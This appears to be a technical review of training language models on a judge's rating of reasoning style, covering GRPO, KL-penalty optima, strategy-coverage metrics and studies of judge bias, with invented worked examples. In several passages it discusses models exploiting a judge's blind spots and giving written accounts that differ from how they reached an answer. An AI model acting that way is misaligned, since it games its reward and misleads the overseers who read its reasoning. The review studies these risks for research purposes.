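# Training language models on a judge's rating of their reasoning style: effects on the strategies they try

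## What it means to train on a judge's rating of reasoning style

To train a language model on a judge's rating of its reasoning style, developers have a second language model, the judge, score how the first model's ideas or reasoning read, and they count that score toward the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge may score clarity, brevity, familiarity or novelty. Developers have reasons to want each of these, but a clear idea can still fail. How such a reward affects a model beyond its prose is an open question. The model might approach problems as before and write up the work better, or it might stop trying methods that read badly, including some that work.

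### The training loop

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that its parameters determine, so two runs on the same question usually differ. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The training program gives the model a problem, samples several complete attempts (rollouts), and assigns each one a number, the reward. It then adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable, and repeats this over thousands of problems. Nobody shows the model a correct method, so training can reinforce a method only if some rollout uses it and scores well.

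In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from checking the result, for example against a known answer, and is called the outcome reward. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the standard setup, in which the model receives a question, writes a chain of thought (the text it produces before answering), and then answers. In their version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, regardless of the chain of thought.

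Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout only with the others on the same problem. If two of four rollouts are right, with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the average is 0 and training reinforces the two right rollouts equally. If a style judge then adds scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the totals become 1.9, 1.3, −0.1 and −0.7, with an average of 0.6. Both right rollouts are still reinforced, but the well-written one is 1.3 above the average and the other only 0.7. If all four answers were right, their outcome rewards would be equal, and the style score alone would determine which rollouts became more likely. *Correct Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on training models that plan for other models, proves that a judge that gives every rollout the same score adds nothing to the ranking within a group.

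Existing methods turn a judge's verdict into a number with a simple formula, given in *Grad2Reward* (2026). The judge reads one criterion and answers true or false, and the rollout earns a fixed weight if the answer is true. Sheng and colleagues apply several such criteria to the chain of thought, such as "avoid tangential explorations". They add up the weights, rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1, and add it to the outcome reward. A wrong answer with the best possible chain of thought then earns 0 and a right answer with the worst earns 1, so style can never lift a wrong answer above a right one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) states that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity. But this weighting does not protect a right method when it competes with another right method that reads better.

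As a further safeguard, Sheng and colleagues keep a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with correct answers across the rollouts on the same question. This ties their reward for reasoning partly to the outcome, unlike a pure style reward.

The in-loop judge is the one whose scores are used in training. Careful experimenters also score the trained model with a held-out judge, a different model that is not used in training, because a rise in the in-loop score may only mean that the trained model has learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

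### What the judge reads

A style judge scores how an idea or a piece of reasoning is expressed, or the kind of thinking it shows, rather than whether it succeeds. The judge may read a proposed idea, a written solution or a chain of thought.

A judge rating a proposed idea has no result to look at. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) provides a concrete rubric with RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 research ideas with novelty judgments by human experts. The version in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) has five levels, and a useless idea can reach the highest because the rubric rates novelty. An idea scores 1 if every aspect already exists in prior work, 2 if it is a minor variation, 3 if it might combine known approaches in new ways or apply them in new contexts, 4 if it introduces new aspects, and 5 if it is absent from existing work and could open new research directions.

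In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the same model graded. The grader checked each plan against ten requirements drawn from a published paper. For each requirement, it listed any breach of seven general guidelines, which included giving a detailed solution, justifying the rationale and overlooking no flaws. The reward was based mainly on the share of requirements without a breach. Most of these criteria concern substance, so the reward is related to a style reward but isn't one.

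Formal proof is the clearest case of a written solution judged as a finished product, because a program has already certified that the proof is correct and only its quality remains to be assessed. *ProofJudge* (2026) concerns Mathlib, the largest library of proofs for the proof checker Lean. Mathlib's human reviewers look at the tidiness of the proof commands, the generality of the intermediate results, the structure and the naming, and above all at whether a proof breaks into parts that others can reuse. For ordinary mathematical prose, *CALM* (2026) has a numerical rubric. A judge awards 10 to 100 points, in steps of ten, for completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification, and is told not to solve the problem itself. *CALM* used the rubric for evaluation, not training, and the text it gave the judge was a chain of thought, graded as if it were a written derivation.

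*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rates the legibility of the chain of thought itself on a scale from 0 to 4. Gibberish, or text in a different language from the question, scores 0. Text that makes sense only in parts scores 2, and text that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. The scale deliberately leaves out correctness, so a confused chain of thought that tries wrong approaches can still score 4 if a person can follow it.

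Few rubrics used in actual training score style alone. The judge in *EAPO* (2026) scores the chain of thought of a medical consultation model during reinforcement learning, giving 35% of the weight to logical coherence, 30% to accurate medical knowledge, 20% to the range of diagnoses considered and 15% to depth and organisation. If the total score rises, it is hard to tell whether the medical content or the presentation improved. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses narrower definitions, and its judges score clarity (specific, precise and unambiguous reasoning) separately from fluency (grammar, sentence structure and transitions).

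### Why a developer would want a style reward

An outcome check scores only the final answer. Sheng and colleagues point out that many different chains of thought therefore earn the same reward if they reach the same answer, and that training can then drift toward shortcuts or brittle strategies. Other fields have no practical outcome check. Goel and colleagues used a grader because carrying out a research plan is slow and expensive, and in medicine it is often impossible to simulate.

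People also have to read what models write. According to *ProofJudge*, easily generated machine proofs put a heavy burden on Mathlib's skilled reviewers even when every proof is valid. Emmons and colleagues care about legibility for safety, because readers can spot an intention to misbehave in a chain of thought only if they can understand the text.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, 2026) bears most directly on research strategies. It describes a team of AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and share findings on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents were scored only on how much of the performance gap between the two models a method recovers. The section "Alien science" reports that the agents' ideas remain understandable for now, and that the researchers spend far less time checking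 these ideas than they would need to think of them. The researchers expect that if developers optimise for outcome rewards alone, hard-to-verify ideas will eventually emerge, and science will turn from understanding into mere hill-climbing. They suggest legibility training for the agents as a remedy.

The suggestion is one sentence long, with no rubric or experiment behind it. The same authors also give a reason for caution. They doubt that agents need research taste, if taste is defined by results, because an approach that sounds very elegant might do worse in practice than simple self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs). Legibility and elegance are different properties, but a judge asked to score legibility could easily reward elegance instead, and a plain method that works would then lose marks. The question has some practical importance because Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in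 *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have since used such agents on ten alignment failures.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes one way to train a model for legibility. A model called the prover writes solutions, and a second model, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. A prover in the helpful role gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier also rates as likely to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, say that a model trained this way is less accurate than one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

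Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents doing alignment research will probably make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to spot. Their example is an agent that names a file scheming_test.py when building a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. The name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. They add that later solutions may rely on concepts that people cannot understand at all.

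This supports legibility training only in part. Such training would help with unfamiliar concepts, if anything can. But the file name in the example is entirely legible, and the reviewer just isn't in the habit of looking there. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A style judge's rating is also a form of approval, so training on it would likewise concentrate the remaining errors among those the judge overlooks.

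### Strategy and style

A strategy is the way a solution attacks a problem, such as finding the smallest value of x² + y² when x + y = 4. Rewording the solution doesn't change the strategy.

One way to find the least value of x² + y² when x + y = 4 is to substitute y = 4 − x and rewrite the sum as 2(x − 2)² + 8, which gives a minimum of 8. Another solution explains in words that the second number must be four minus the first, so the sum of the squares equals eight plus twice a square, and since a square is never negative, the least value is eight. These two solutions look quite different but use the same strategy. A third solution uses a new strategy, treating x² + y² as the squared distance from the origin to a point on the line x + y = 4. The shortest path from the origin to the line is the perpendicular, which meets the line at (2, 2), so the least squared distance is again 8.

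In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define two correct solutions as following different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus pure geometry. The definition leaves some room for disagreement. When 17 annotators applied it to 80 pairs of solutions, with two labels per pair, the labels agreed on 80% of the pairs.

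*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for research ideas. It represents an idea as a pair ⟨S, T⟩, where S is the scientific substance (the problem, the mechanism, the testable contributions) and T is the presentation (length, confidence, rhetoric, claims of novelty). If a rewrite changes only T, a judge of substance should give both versions the same score, and any systematic shift is bias. Keeping S fixed takes care in practice. For example, one of the paper's rewrites makes an idea more verbose by expanding the description, and must do so without adding content.

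Some properties of reasoning style are hard to separate from the method. Verbosity can be added or removed without changing the method, but familiarity, brevity and novelty often depend on it. The geometric solution above is short because its method takes only three steps, and rewording an unfamiliar technique won't make it familiar. A judge that scores familiarity, brevity or novelty is therefore scoring strategies, whether or not the developer intended it.

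### Measuring a loss of strategies

A model's strategy distribution on a problem is the set of probabilities with which it picks each strategy. Suppose a model solves the problem above by algebra in 50% of its attempts, by geometry in 25% and by calculus in 25%, and that after training the shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. The distribution has narrowed because the model now relies mostly on algebra and no longer uses calculus.

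Any claim that training narrowed a model's distribution of strategies needs a stated baseline. This is usually the reference model, which is the model before the training stage under study. But outcome reward may narrow the distribution on its own, so measuring the effect of a style reward also requires a second model given the same training without the judge.

Approach coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions. If pᵢ is the share of correct solutions that use strategy i, and the draws are independent, cov@N is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all strategies. With four draws, coverage in the example falls from 2.30 strategies to 1.34. Lee and colleagues estimate coverage by sampling solutions and having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort them by strategy. Before any reinforcement learning, the open model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.956 strategies among 16 correct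 solutions. The problems were chosen because each can be solved with at least three strategies.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its attempts over a fixed list of categories. It is calculated in bits as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attempts in category i. It is zero when every attempt falls in one category and rises as the spread becomes more even. In the example, it drops from 1.5 bits to 0.47. Wen and colleagues computed it over eleven families of research method, using Anthropic's model Claude to assign each idea to a family. If six of nine agents worked on self-training and three on distillation, the entropy would be 0.92 bits. If all nine worked in different families, it would be 3.17 bits.

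Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right a quarter of the time has a pass@8 of 0.90. Pass@k doesn't measure which strategies a model uses, but it can reveal that the model has lost some. Suppose there are two further problems, one that can be solved only with algebra and one only with calculus, and the model divides its attempts between strategies in the same proportions as before.

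| Measure in the example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra / geometry / calculus | 50% / 25% / 25% | 90% / 10% / 0% |
| cov@4, where all three strategies work | 2.30 | 1.34 |
| Entropy | 1.50 bits | 0.47 bits |
| pass@1, average of the two further problems | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| pass@8, average of the two further problems | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The trained model looks better when it gets one attempt at each problem, but with eight attempts it solves only half of what it could before training, because it no longer tries calculus.

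Each measure has a limitation. Approach coverage counts only correct solutions, so it doesn't detect the loss of a strategy that has not worked yet. Pass@k stays high on problems that the surviving strategy can solve, even if other strategies have disappeared. Entropy depends on the list of categories. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a model's strategies with a set of human strategies for each problem, and reports the proportion the model recovers and any valid strategies the human set lacks. Measures of textual difference are unreliable. Lee and colleagues found that light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make two solutions with the same approach measure as more different than two solutions with different approaches.

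### Three possible responses to a style reward

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a judge's rating of its reasoning style and also counted the strategies it tried, so the evidence has to come from related cases. In principle, a model can respond to this training in three ways, which can occur together.

The model may keep its strategy and change only how it explains it. For example, it may still complete the square but write the steps in full sentences. Kim and Lee design their method around this kind of change. They train a solver for correctness alone, freeze it, and train a separate translator to put its solutions into checkable form while keeping the answers. Without this separation, training could change more than the wording. When Goel and colleagues trained a model on a grader's reward, its research plans grew much longer and they had to impose a length limit.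 The plans' wording changed, and their substance may have changed too.

The model may change its strategy. If the judge gives higher marks to geometric arguments, the model shifts from algebra to geometry. This does no harm on the sum of squares, and it would even help where readable methods are also more reliable, which Sheng and colleagues' correlation filter relies on. It does harm on problems that only the lower-rated method can solve.

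Or the model's account may stop matching how it reached the answer. For example, it finds 8 by trying a few values, then presents a solution that uses the perpendicular. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is about this general problem. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can yet measure directly whether a chain of thought reflects the computation inside the model. They also argue that on hard enough tasks a model needs the chain of thought to get the answer at all, which should make it less likely to be merely decorative. The model doesn't need the written solution in the same way, so if the judge reads only the solution, the model can reason one way in its chain of thought and present something else.

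Rewording raises the style score without changing approach coverage or pass@k. A change of strategy changes approach coverage or the entropy, and lowers pass@k wherever the abandoned method was the only one that worked. A mismatched account is harder to measure, because coverage and entropy both depend on a judge that sorts solutions by their written text. The judge would record a move from algebra to geometry that never happened, while pass@k, which doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, would stay the same.

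## Theory: how a reward for style changes the choice of strategy

Whether a model rewords its solutions or abandons some of its strategies depends on the judge's taste, how easily the model can word each strategy to suit the judge, and how the training algorithm combines the judge's score with the outcome reward. Published formulas cover the last two factors, although most of them were developed for correctness or length penalties, not style judges. The worked examples below are original calculations with invented numbers, not experimental results.

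### The best a model can do when drifting has a price

Developers often want a higher reward without letting the model drift far from the reference model, so they subtract a penalty for drift. For a single problem, let y be a complete write-up, meaning everything the model produces in one rollout. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model produces y, p(y) the probability under the trained model, and R(y) the total reward. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

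Σ p(y)·R(y) − β · Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible write-ups and log is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

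R(y) − β·(log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

So log p(y) equals log p₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every write-up, and therefore

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here exp(z) means e to the power z, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s.

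A strategy covers many write-ups, so its share is the sum of their probabilities. If P₀(s) is the share of strategy s in the reference model and P(s) its share after training, then

P(s) = P₀(s) · A(s) / Z,

where A(s) is the average of exp(R(y)/β) over the write-ups of s, each counted as often as the reference model produces it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) has essentially the same formula for the opening steps of an answer, whose value is β times the logarithm of this average over all the ways of continuing. If the opening steps settle the strategy, the two formulas coincide.

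The exponential makes A(s) depend far more on a strategy's best write-ups than on its typical ones, especially when β is small. The model can therefore keep using a strategy that usually reads badly if it sometimes reads well.

### What happens to a strategy the judge dislikes

Suppose a model uses one strategy in 5% of its attempts and other strategies in the remaining 95%. After the developer's weighting, the style score of the first strategy is always 0.4 below that of the others, which all score the same. Let β be 0.1, and leave out the outcome reward for now. Only differences in reward matter, so the others can count as 0 and the disliked strategy as −0.4. Its average A is exp(−4), about 0.018, against 1 for the others. Its new share is

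0.05 × 0.018 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.018) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. With 64 samples, the chance of seeing the strategy at least once falls from 96% to about 6%.

If one in ten of the strategy's write-ups already scores as well as those of other strategies, its average becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.018, or 0.116, and its share falls only to about 0.6%. The chance of seeing it in 64 samples is then 32%. About 86% of the attempts that still use the strategy are well worded, so the reward has changed the wording and made the strategy much rarer. If half of the write-ups had scored well from the start, the share would have fallen only to 2.6%.

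| β | Share after training, no write-up scores well | Share after training, one in ten scores well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.61% |
| 0.04 | 0.0002% | 0.52% |

If the judge rates no write-up of the strategy highly, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.04 makes the strategy several hundred times rarer. If it rates one in ten highly, the strategy's share of attempts hardly changes, because those write-ups made up 0.5% of all attempts before training and training doesn't suppress them. The effect therefore depends heavily on which property the judge rates. Rewording can't make a technique familiar, so when the judge rates familiarity, most rare strategies fall in the middle column, where no write-up gets a high rating.

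GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how strongly a small reward difference can affect the optimal policy. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, makes the better output about 10⁴³ times more likely at the optimum. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for whole strategies. When the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best one. With two equally likely strategies and β = 0.1, a gap of 0.46 is enough to give the better one 99% of the probability.

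*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same kind of penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every option the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The apparent conflict with the example is mostly about the meaning of "collapse". The disliked strategy does keep a probability of 0.1%, but a developer who draws 64 samples will usually not see it.

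A style reward can also widen the range of strategies a model uses. Suppose the judge rewards novelty by giving a higher score to a strategy that starts with a 5% share. A bonus of 0.29 over the other strategies raises that share to about half, and a bonus of 0.4 raises it to 74%. Rewarding novelty can therefore make a rare strategy common, but too large a bonus makes it the new dominant strategy.

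The figures for strategies that the model can reword may be too mild, because the formula describes the end point of perfect training, and the model has to sample good write-ups before training can reinforce them. In the example they make up 0.5% of all attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing one, compared with a 52% chance of containing a badly worded attempt at the same strategy. Most of the sampled attempts at the strategy will therefore get low style ratings. Huang and colleagues measured how an update on one solution changes the probability of another, using correct solutions by the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found that the probabilities of solutions by the same method tend to rise and fall together much more than those of solutions by different methods. If that also holds for style, punishing the clumsy write-ups will make the good ones less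 likely too, and the strategy may become rare before the model learns to present it well.

### Adding the outcome reward

When every strategy solves a problem equally often, the outcome reward multiplies every strategy's average by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the disliked strategy still ends up at 0.1%.

The outcome reward also leaves any earlier imbalance between strategies in place. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however small β is. *SAGE* (2026) notes that because the update multiplies existing probabilities, rare approaches stay rare even when they are right. A style penalty on a rare approach therefore adds to a disadvantage that the outcome reward does not remove.

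The disliked strategy does much better when it is the only one that works. Suppose it succeeds half the time and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. With the style gap still at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the strategy's share rises from 5% to 91%. It would keep its original 5% even if it succeeded only 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts.

That figure is too optimistic because it assumes the model can learn to produce only the successful write-ups. If the model can change only how often it tries each strategy, and its success rate within each strategy stays fixed, exp(average reward/β) replaces the average of exp(R/β). The strategy then needs a success rate of 40%, equal to the style gap, to keep its share. With a success rate of 50%, its share rises to only 13%. Real training presumably falls between these two cases. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when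 a model cannot represent the ideal distribution and β is small, training tends to settle on a few valid outputs instead of spreading over all of them.

The calculation also treats each problem separately, although the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, report that when training reduces the variety of answers on solved problems, variety also falls on unsolved ones. So a strategy could become rare on easy problems, where several methods work and the judge's preference decides among them, and then be missing on a hard problem where nothing else works. This is probably the most plausible way for a style reward to make a model miss a solution.

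Many developers leave out the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps a model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers is accurate everywhere, so they set β to zero. A style judge has blind spots, so adding one restores the original reason for the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal policy produces only the write-ups with the highest total reward, and even a tiny preference for style decides between two correct methods.

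### Why GRPO makes the problem worse

According to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, GRPO and its predecessor PPO dominate current training. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which sampled 64 outputs per question. As in the earlier example of four rollouts, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, to get the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

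When all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, only their style scores differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight that the developer gave to style. Halving the weight halves both each rollout's distance from the average and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a group of two rollouts retains only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes the same effect in training with several rewards, where a pair of rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0 and 2.

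Take a group of 16 in which one rollout uses the disliked strategy. The other 15 fail, and all have the same style score. Counting their reward as 0, the odd rollout earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. Call this reward r. The group average is r/16, so the odd rollout lies 15r/16 away from it. The standard deviation is √15/16 times the size of r. Dividing one by the other leaves √15, with the sign of r:

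- if the rollout succeeds, its advantage is +3.87;
- if it fails, its advantage is −3.87.

If the strategy succeeds with probability q, its average advantage is 3.87 × (2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half. (The factor is 3.75 in programs that compute the standard deviation with 15 in the denominator instead of 16.) A strategy that solves the problem one time in ten averages −3.10, even though nothing else ever solves it. With outcome reward alone, it would average +0.39. Each time it fails, the 15 other failures each receive an advantage of +0.26, so training reinforces methods that have never worked, because the judge rates their style higher.

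Reducing the style weight doesn't help in this case, because a gap of 0.01 gives the same −3.87 as a gap of 0.4. The effect fades only when the gap is about as small as the constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Judges rarely give 16 texts exactly the same score, so in practice the 15 others would differ a little and the figure would be less extreme. But dividing by the standard deviation would then also scale the noise in the judge's scores up to full size.

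When all 16 rollouts succeed, the one the judge dislikes again gets −3.87, the same penalty a rollout gets for being the only wrong answer in its group.

The division also weakens the penalty for drift, because dividing rewards by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. In the group where every attempt succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.097, so a β of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.01. If every group were like this one, the disliked strategy's average would be exp(−41) instead of exp(−4).

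Song and colleagues note, however, that the usual way of estimating the penalty in GRPO minimises the divergence from the reference model to the trained one, rather than the reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this version as β·p₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This version penalises low rewards less sharply. With the original numbers and no division, the disliked strategy ends with a probability of 1.0% instead of 0.1%, which is still a fivefold loss.

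PPO estimates the expected reward with a second trained model instead of a group average. Liu and colleagues point out that when reinforcement learning normalises advantages, it usually does so across a whole batch of questions. Other questions in the batch still have both right and wrong answers, so the spread of advantages stays large and a style reward with a small weight still has only a small effect.

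### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how several changes affect the same group of 16 rollouts. The first three columns of numbers are for a problem that only the disliked strategy can solve. The last column gives that strategy's advantage on an easy problem that all 16 rollouts solve.

| Training reward | Advantage if it succeeds | Advantage if it fails | Success rate needed to gain ground | Advantage when all 16 succeed |
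|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +3.87 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Outcome plus style | +3.87 | −3.87 | above 50% | −3.87 |
| Outcome plus style, no division | +0.56 | −0.38 | above 40% | −0.38 |
| Style for correct rollouts only | +3.87 | 0 | any | −3.87 |
| Style for correct rollouts only, no division | +0.56 | 0 | any | −0.38 |
| Threshold that the strategy passes | +3.87 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Threshold that the strategy misses | +3.87 | −3.87 | above 50% | −3.87 |

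Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division for a different reason, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. They observed that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for a group of eight with one correct answer, the division enlarges the advantages nearly threefold. With outcome reward alone, the division changes how much each question counts, but it never gives a correct answer a negative advantage.

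With a style reward, removing the division lets the style weight set the break-even success rate again. The average advantage in the example becomes 15/16 × (q − 0.4), so a strategy breaks even when its success rate q equals the weighted style gap. If a developer reduces that gap to 0.05, training favors any strategy that succeeds more than 5% of the time. Success rates on hard problems are that low, though, so even a modest style weight can still suppress a method that works one time in fifty.

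*GDPO* keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately before adding the results. If the developer multiplies the normalised style score by a weight w, the break-even rate in the example is w, whatever the size of the gap. This preserves the developer's weight but discards the judge's rating of how much worse the strategy reads, so a trivial difference in style is penalised as much as a glaring one.

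**Rewarding style only in correct rollouts** completely solves the problem of the hard question. If all 16 rollouts fail, they all earn zero, so the reward favors no strategy. If the disliked strategy succeeds, it earns more than the rollouts that failed, as long as the reward for a correct answer stays above zero after any deduction for style.

A reward for style can give correct answers negative advantages, even on easy questions, and studies of length penalties have run into the same difficulty. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), adding a length penalty lowers the advantage of a correct but long answer from 1 to −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, those longer than average may inevitably receive negative advantages, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

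In the group of 16, a correct rollout with a style gap of 0.4 gets a negative advantage once at least ten of the other 15 succeed. With a gap of 0.1, at least 14 must succeed. A smaller weight therefore helps in mixed groups, even with the division. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* sets its penalty so that a fully correct answer of average length never gets a negative advantage. That protects typical answers, but not a rare strategy that reads badly. *DRPO* goes further by shrinking the learning signal for long correct answers without ever making it negative. Even then, a strategy can still lose share if its rivals are reinforced more, because probabilities add up to 1.

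Another safeguard is to use only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, since other groups contain no information about correctness. Huang and colleagues describe this rule in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In the example, it removes the −3.87 on both the hard and the easy problem. Groups have to be selected by correctness alone, since any style difference would make the total rewards unequal. Song and colleagues similarly switched off a bonus for rarely seen answers whenever all answers in a group were correct, because the bonus would otherwise have dominated training. Neither rule covers groups that are nearly all correct. If 14 well-liked rollouts succeed, one fails and the disliked one succeeds, the disliked rollout still gets −1.23.

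**Using a threshold.** The judge can decide only whether a write-up is good enough, and give every one that passes the same style score. *DLER* (2025) describes a simple version for length, in which answers over a fixed limit earn zero and shorter ones face no graded penalty. If the disliked strategy's write-ups pass, all the style scores are equal and the judge doesn't affect the choice of strategy. If they fail, the gap is the full value of passing, which may be larger than the original 0.4. In the formula for the optimum, the strategy's share then depends on how many of its write-ups pass. If one in ten passes and a pass is worth 0.4, its share falls to the same 0.6% as before.

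A threshold therefore suits properties with a natural minimum. A developer who wants readers to be able to follow the reasoning can set the threshold at that level, and a clumsy but comprehensible method will pass. Familiarity has no obvious minimum of this kind, and any threshold high enough to have an effect excludes unfamiliar methods outright.

MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, adjusts the rewards of all outputs above a chosen reward threshold so that the optimal policy gives each of them the same probability. If the threshold were set at "correct and readable", MARA would remove both the effect of the judge's preferences among write-ups above it and the advantage of write-ups that were already common. But it equalises probability across write-ups, not strategies, so a strategy that can be phrased in a thousand ways would still get far more attempts than one that can be phrased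 in ten.

Before training, Huang and colleagues have another model propose four solution methods for each problem, and they give each method its own set of rollouts. During training, a penalty holds back methods whose correct solutions are gaining probability faster than the others and supports those that lag behind. Under their assumptions, every method keeps some probability in the long run. They designed the penalty for training on outcomes alone, but it doesn't depend on why a method lags, so it should also work when the cause is a style judge. It can only preserve methods that the other model proposed.

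## Studies of judges: which ideas and reasoning they rate highly

A style reward pushes a model toward whatever the judge rates highly, so it helps to know what that is before training on the judge's scores. A judge makes a wording error when it gives the same idea different scores depending on its wording, and a strategy error when it gives an unfamiliar strategy a low score however it is worded.

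Suppose a judge reads the geometric solution to the sum-of-squares problem. If it gives 0.9 for confident prose and 0.6 for hesitant prose, it makes a wording error, and the model can keep using geometry and learn to write confidently. If it never gives geometry more than 0.5, it makes a strategy error, and the model can score higher only by dropping geometry. A strategy error therefore always puts a working method at risk, while a wording error does so mainly when well-worded attempts are rare, as in the earlier calculations. If the developer asked the judge to rate familiarity, a low score for an unfamiliar strategy is correct but has the same effect on the model.

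None of the studies below trained an idea-generating model on the judges' scores. Most of the judges rated novelty or overall quality, not style alone.

### The same idea in different words

SciStyleBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, tests mainly for errors that judges make because of how an idea is worded. Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Nine versions keep the substance, such as a paraphrase, a verbose version, an overconfident version and one that stresses novelty. The other six change the substance, for example by removing supporting detail or adding a logical flaw. Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity under three conditions: without any literature, with papers from the same field, and with 50 papers retrieved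 for that idea.

The benchmark's style bias index is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and a simple paraphrase. For the four general-purpose judges it was 0.566 points. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, followed by feasibility at 0.702. The clarity difference may not be an error, since a verbose text can be less clear. The feasibility difference is harder to justify, because confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

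The index shows that a judge's scores are unstable, but not which style scores higher, so we can't use it to predict which style a model would learn to write in. Random variation in the scores also raises the index. The instability affects which ideas get picked. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas under each style, restyling changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30.

Some of this movement may come from rewrites that changed the scientific substance as well as the style. Human annotators found that about 93% of a sample of rewrites meant to change only the style preserved the substance. The figure was 87.5% for the version that combined a grand narrative, claims of novelty and promised applications.

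The same judges were also poor at recognising stronger ideas. They gave the stronger version of an idea a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs, with ties counted as failures. A strong idea in plain wording beat a weak one in persuasive wording 55.4% of the time. A model trained on such scores could often gain as much from more persuasive wording as from a better idea.

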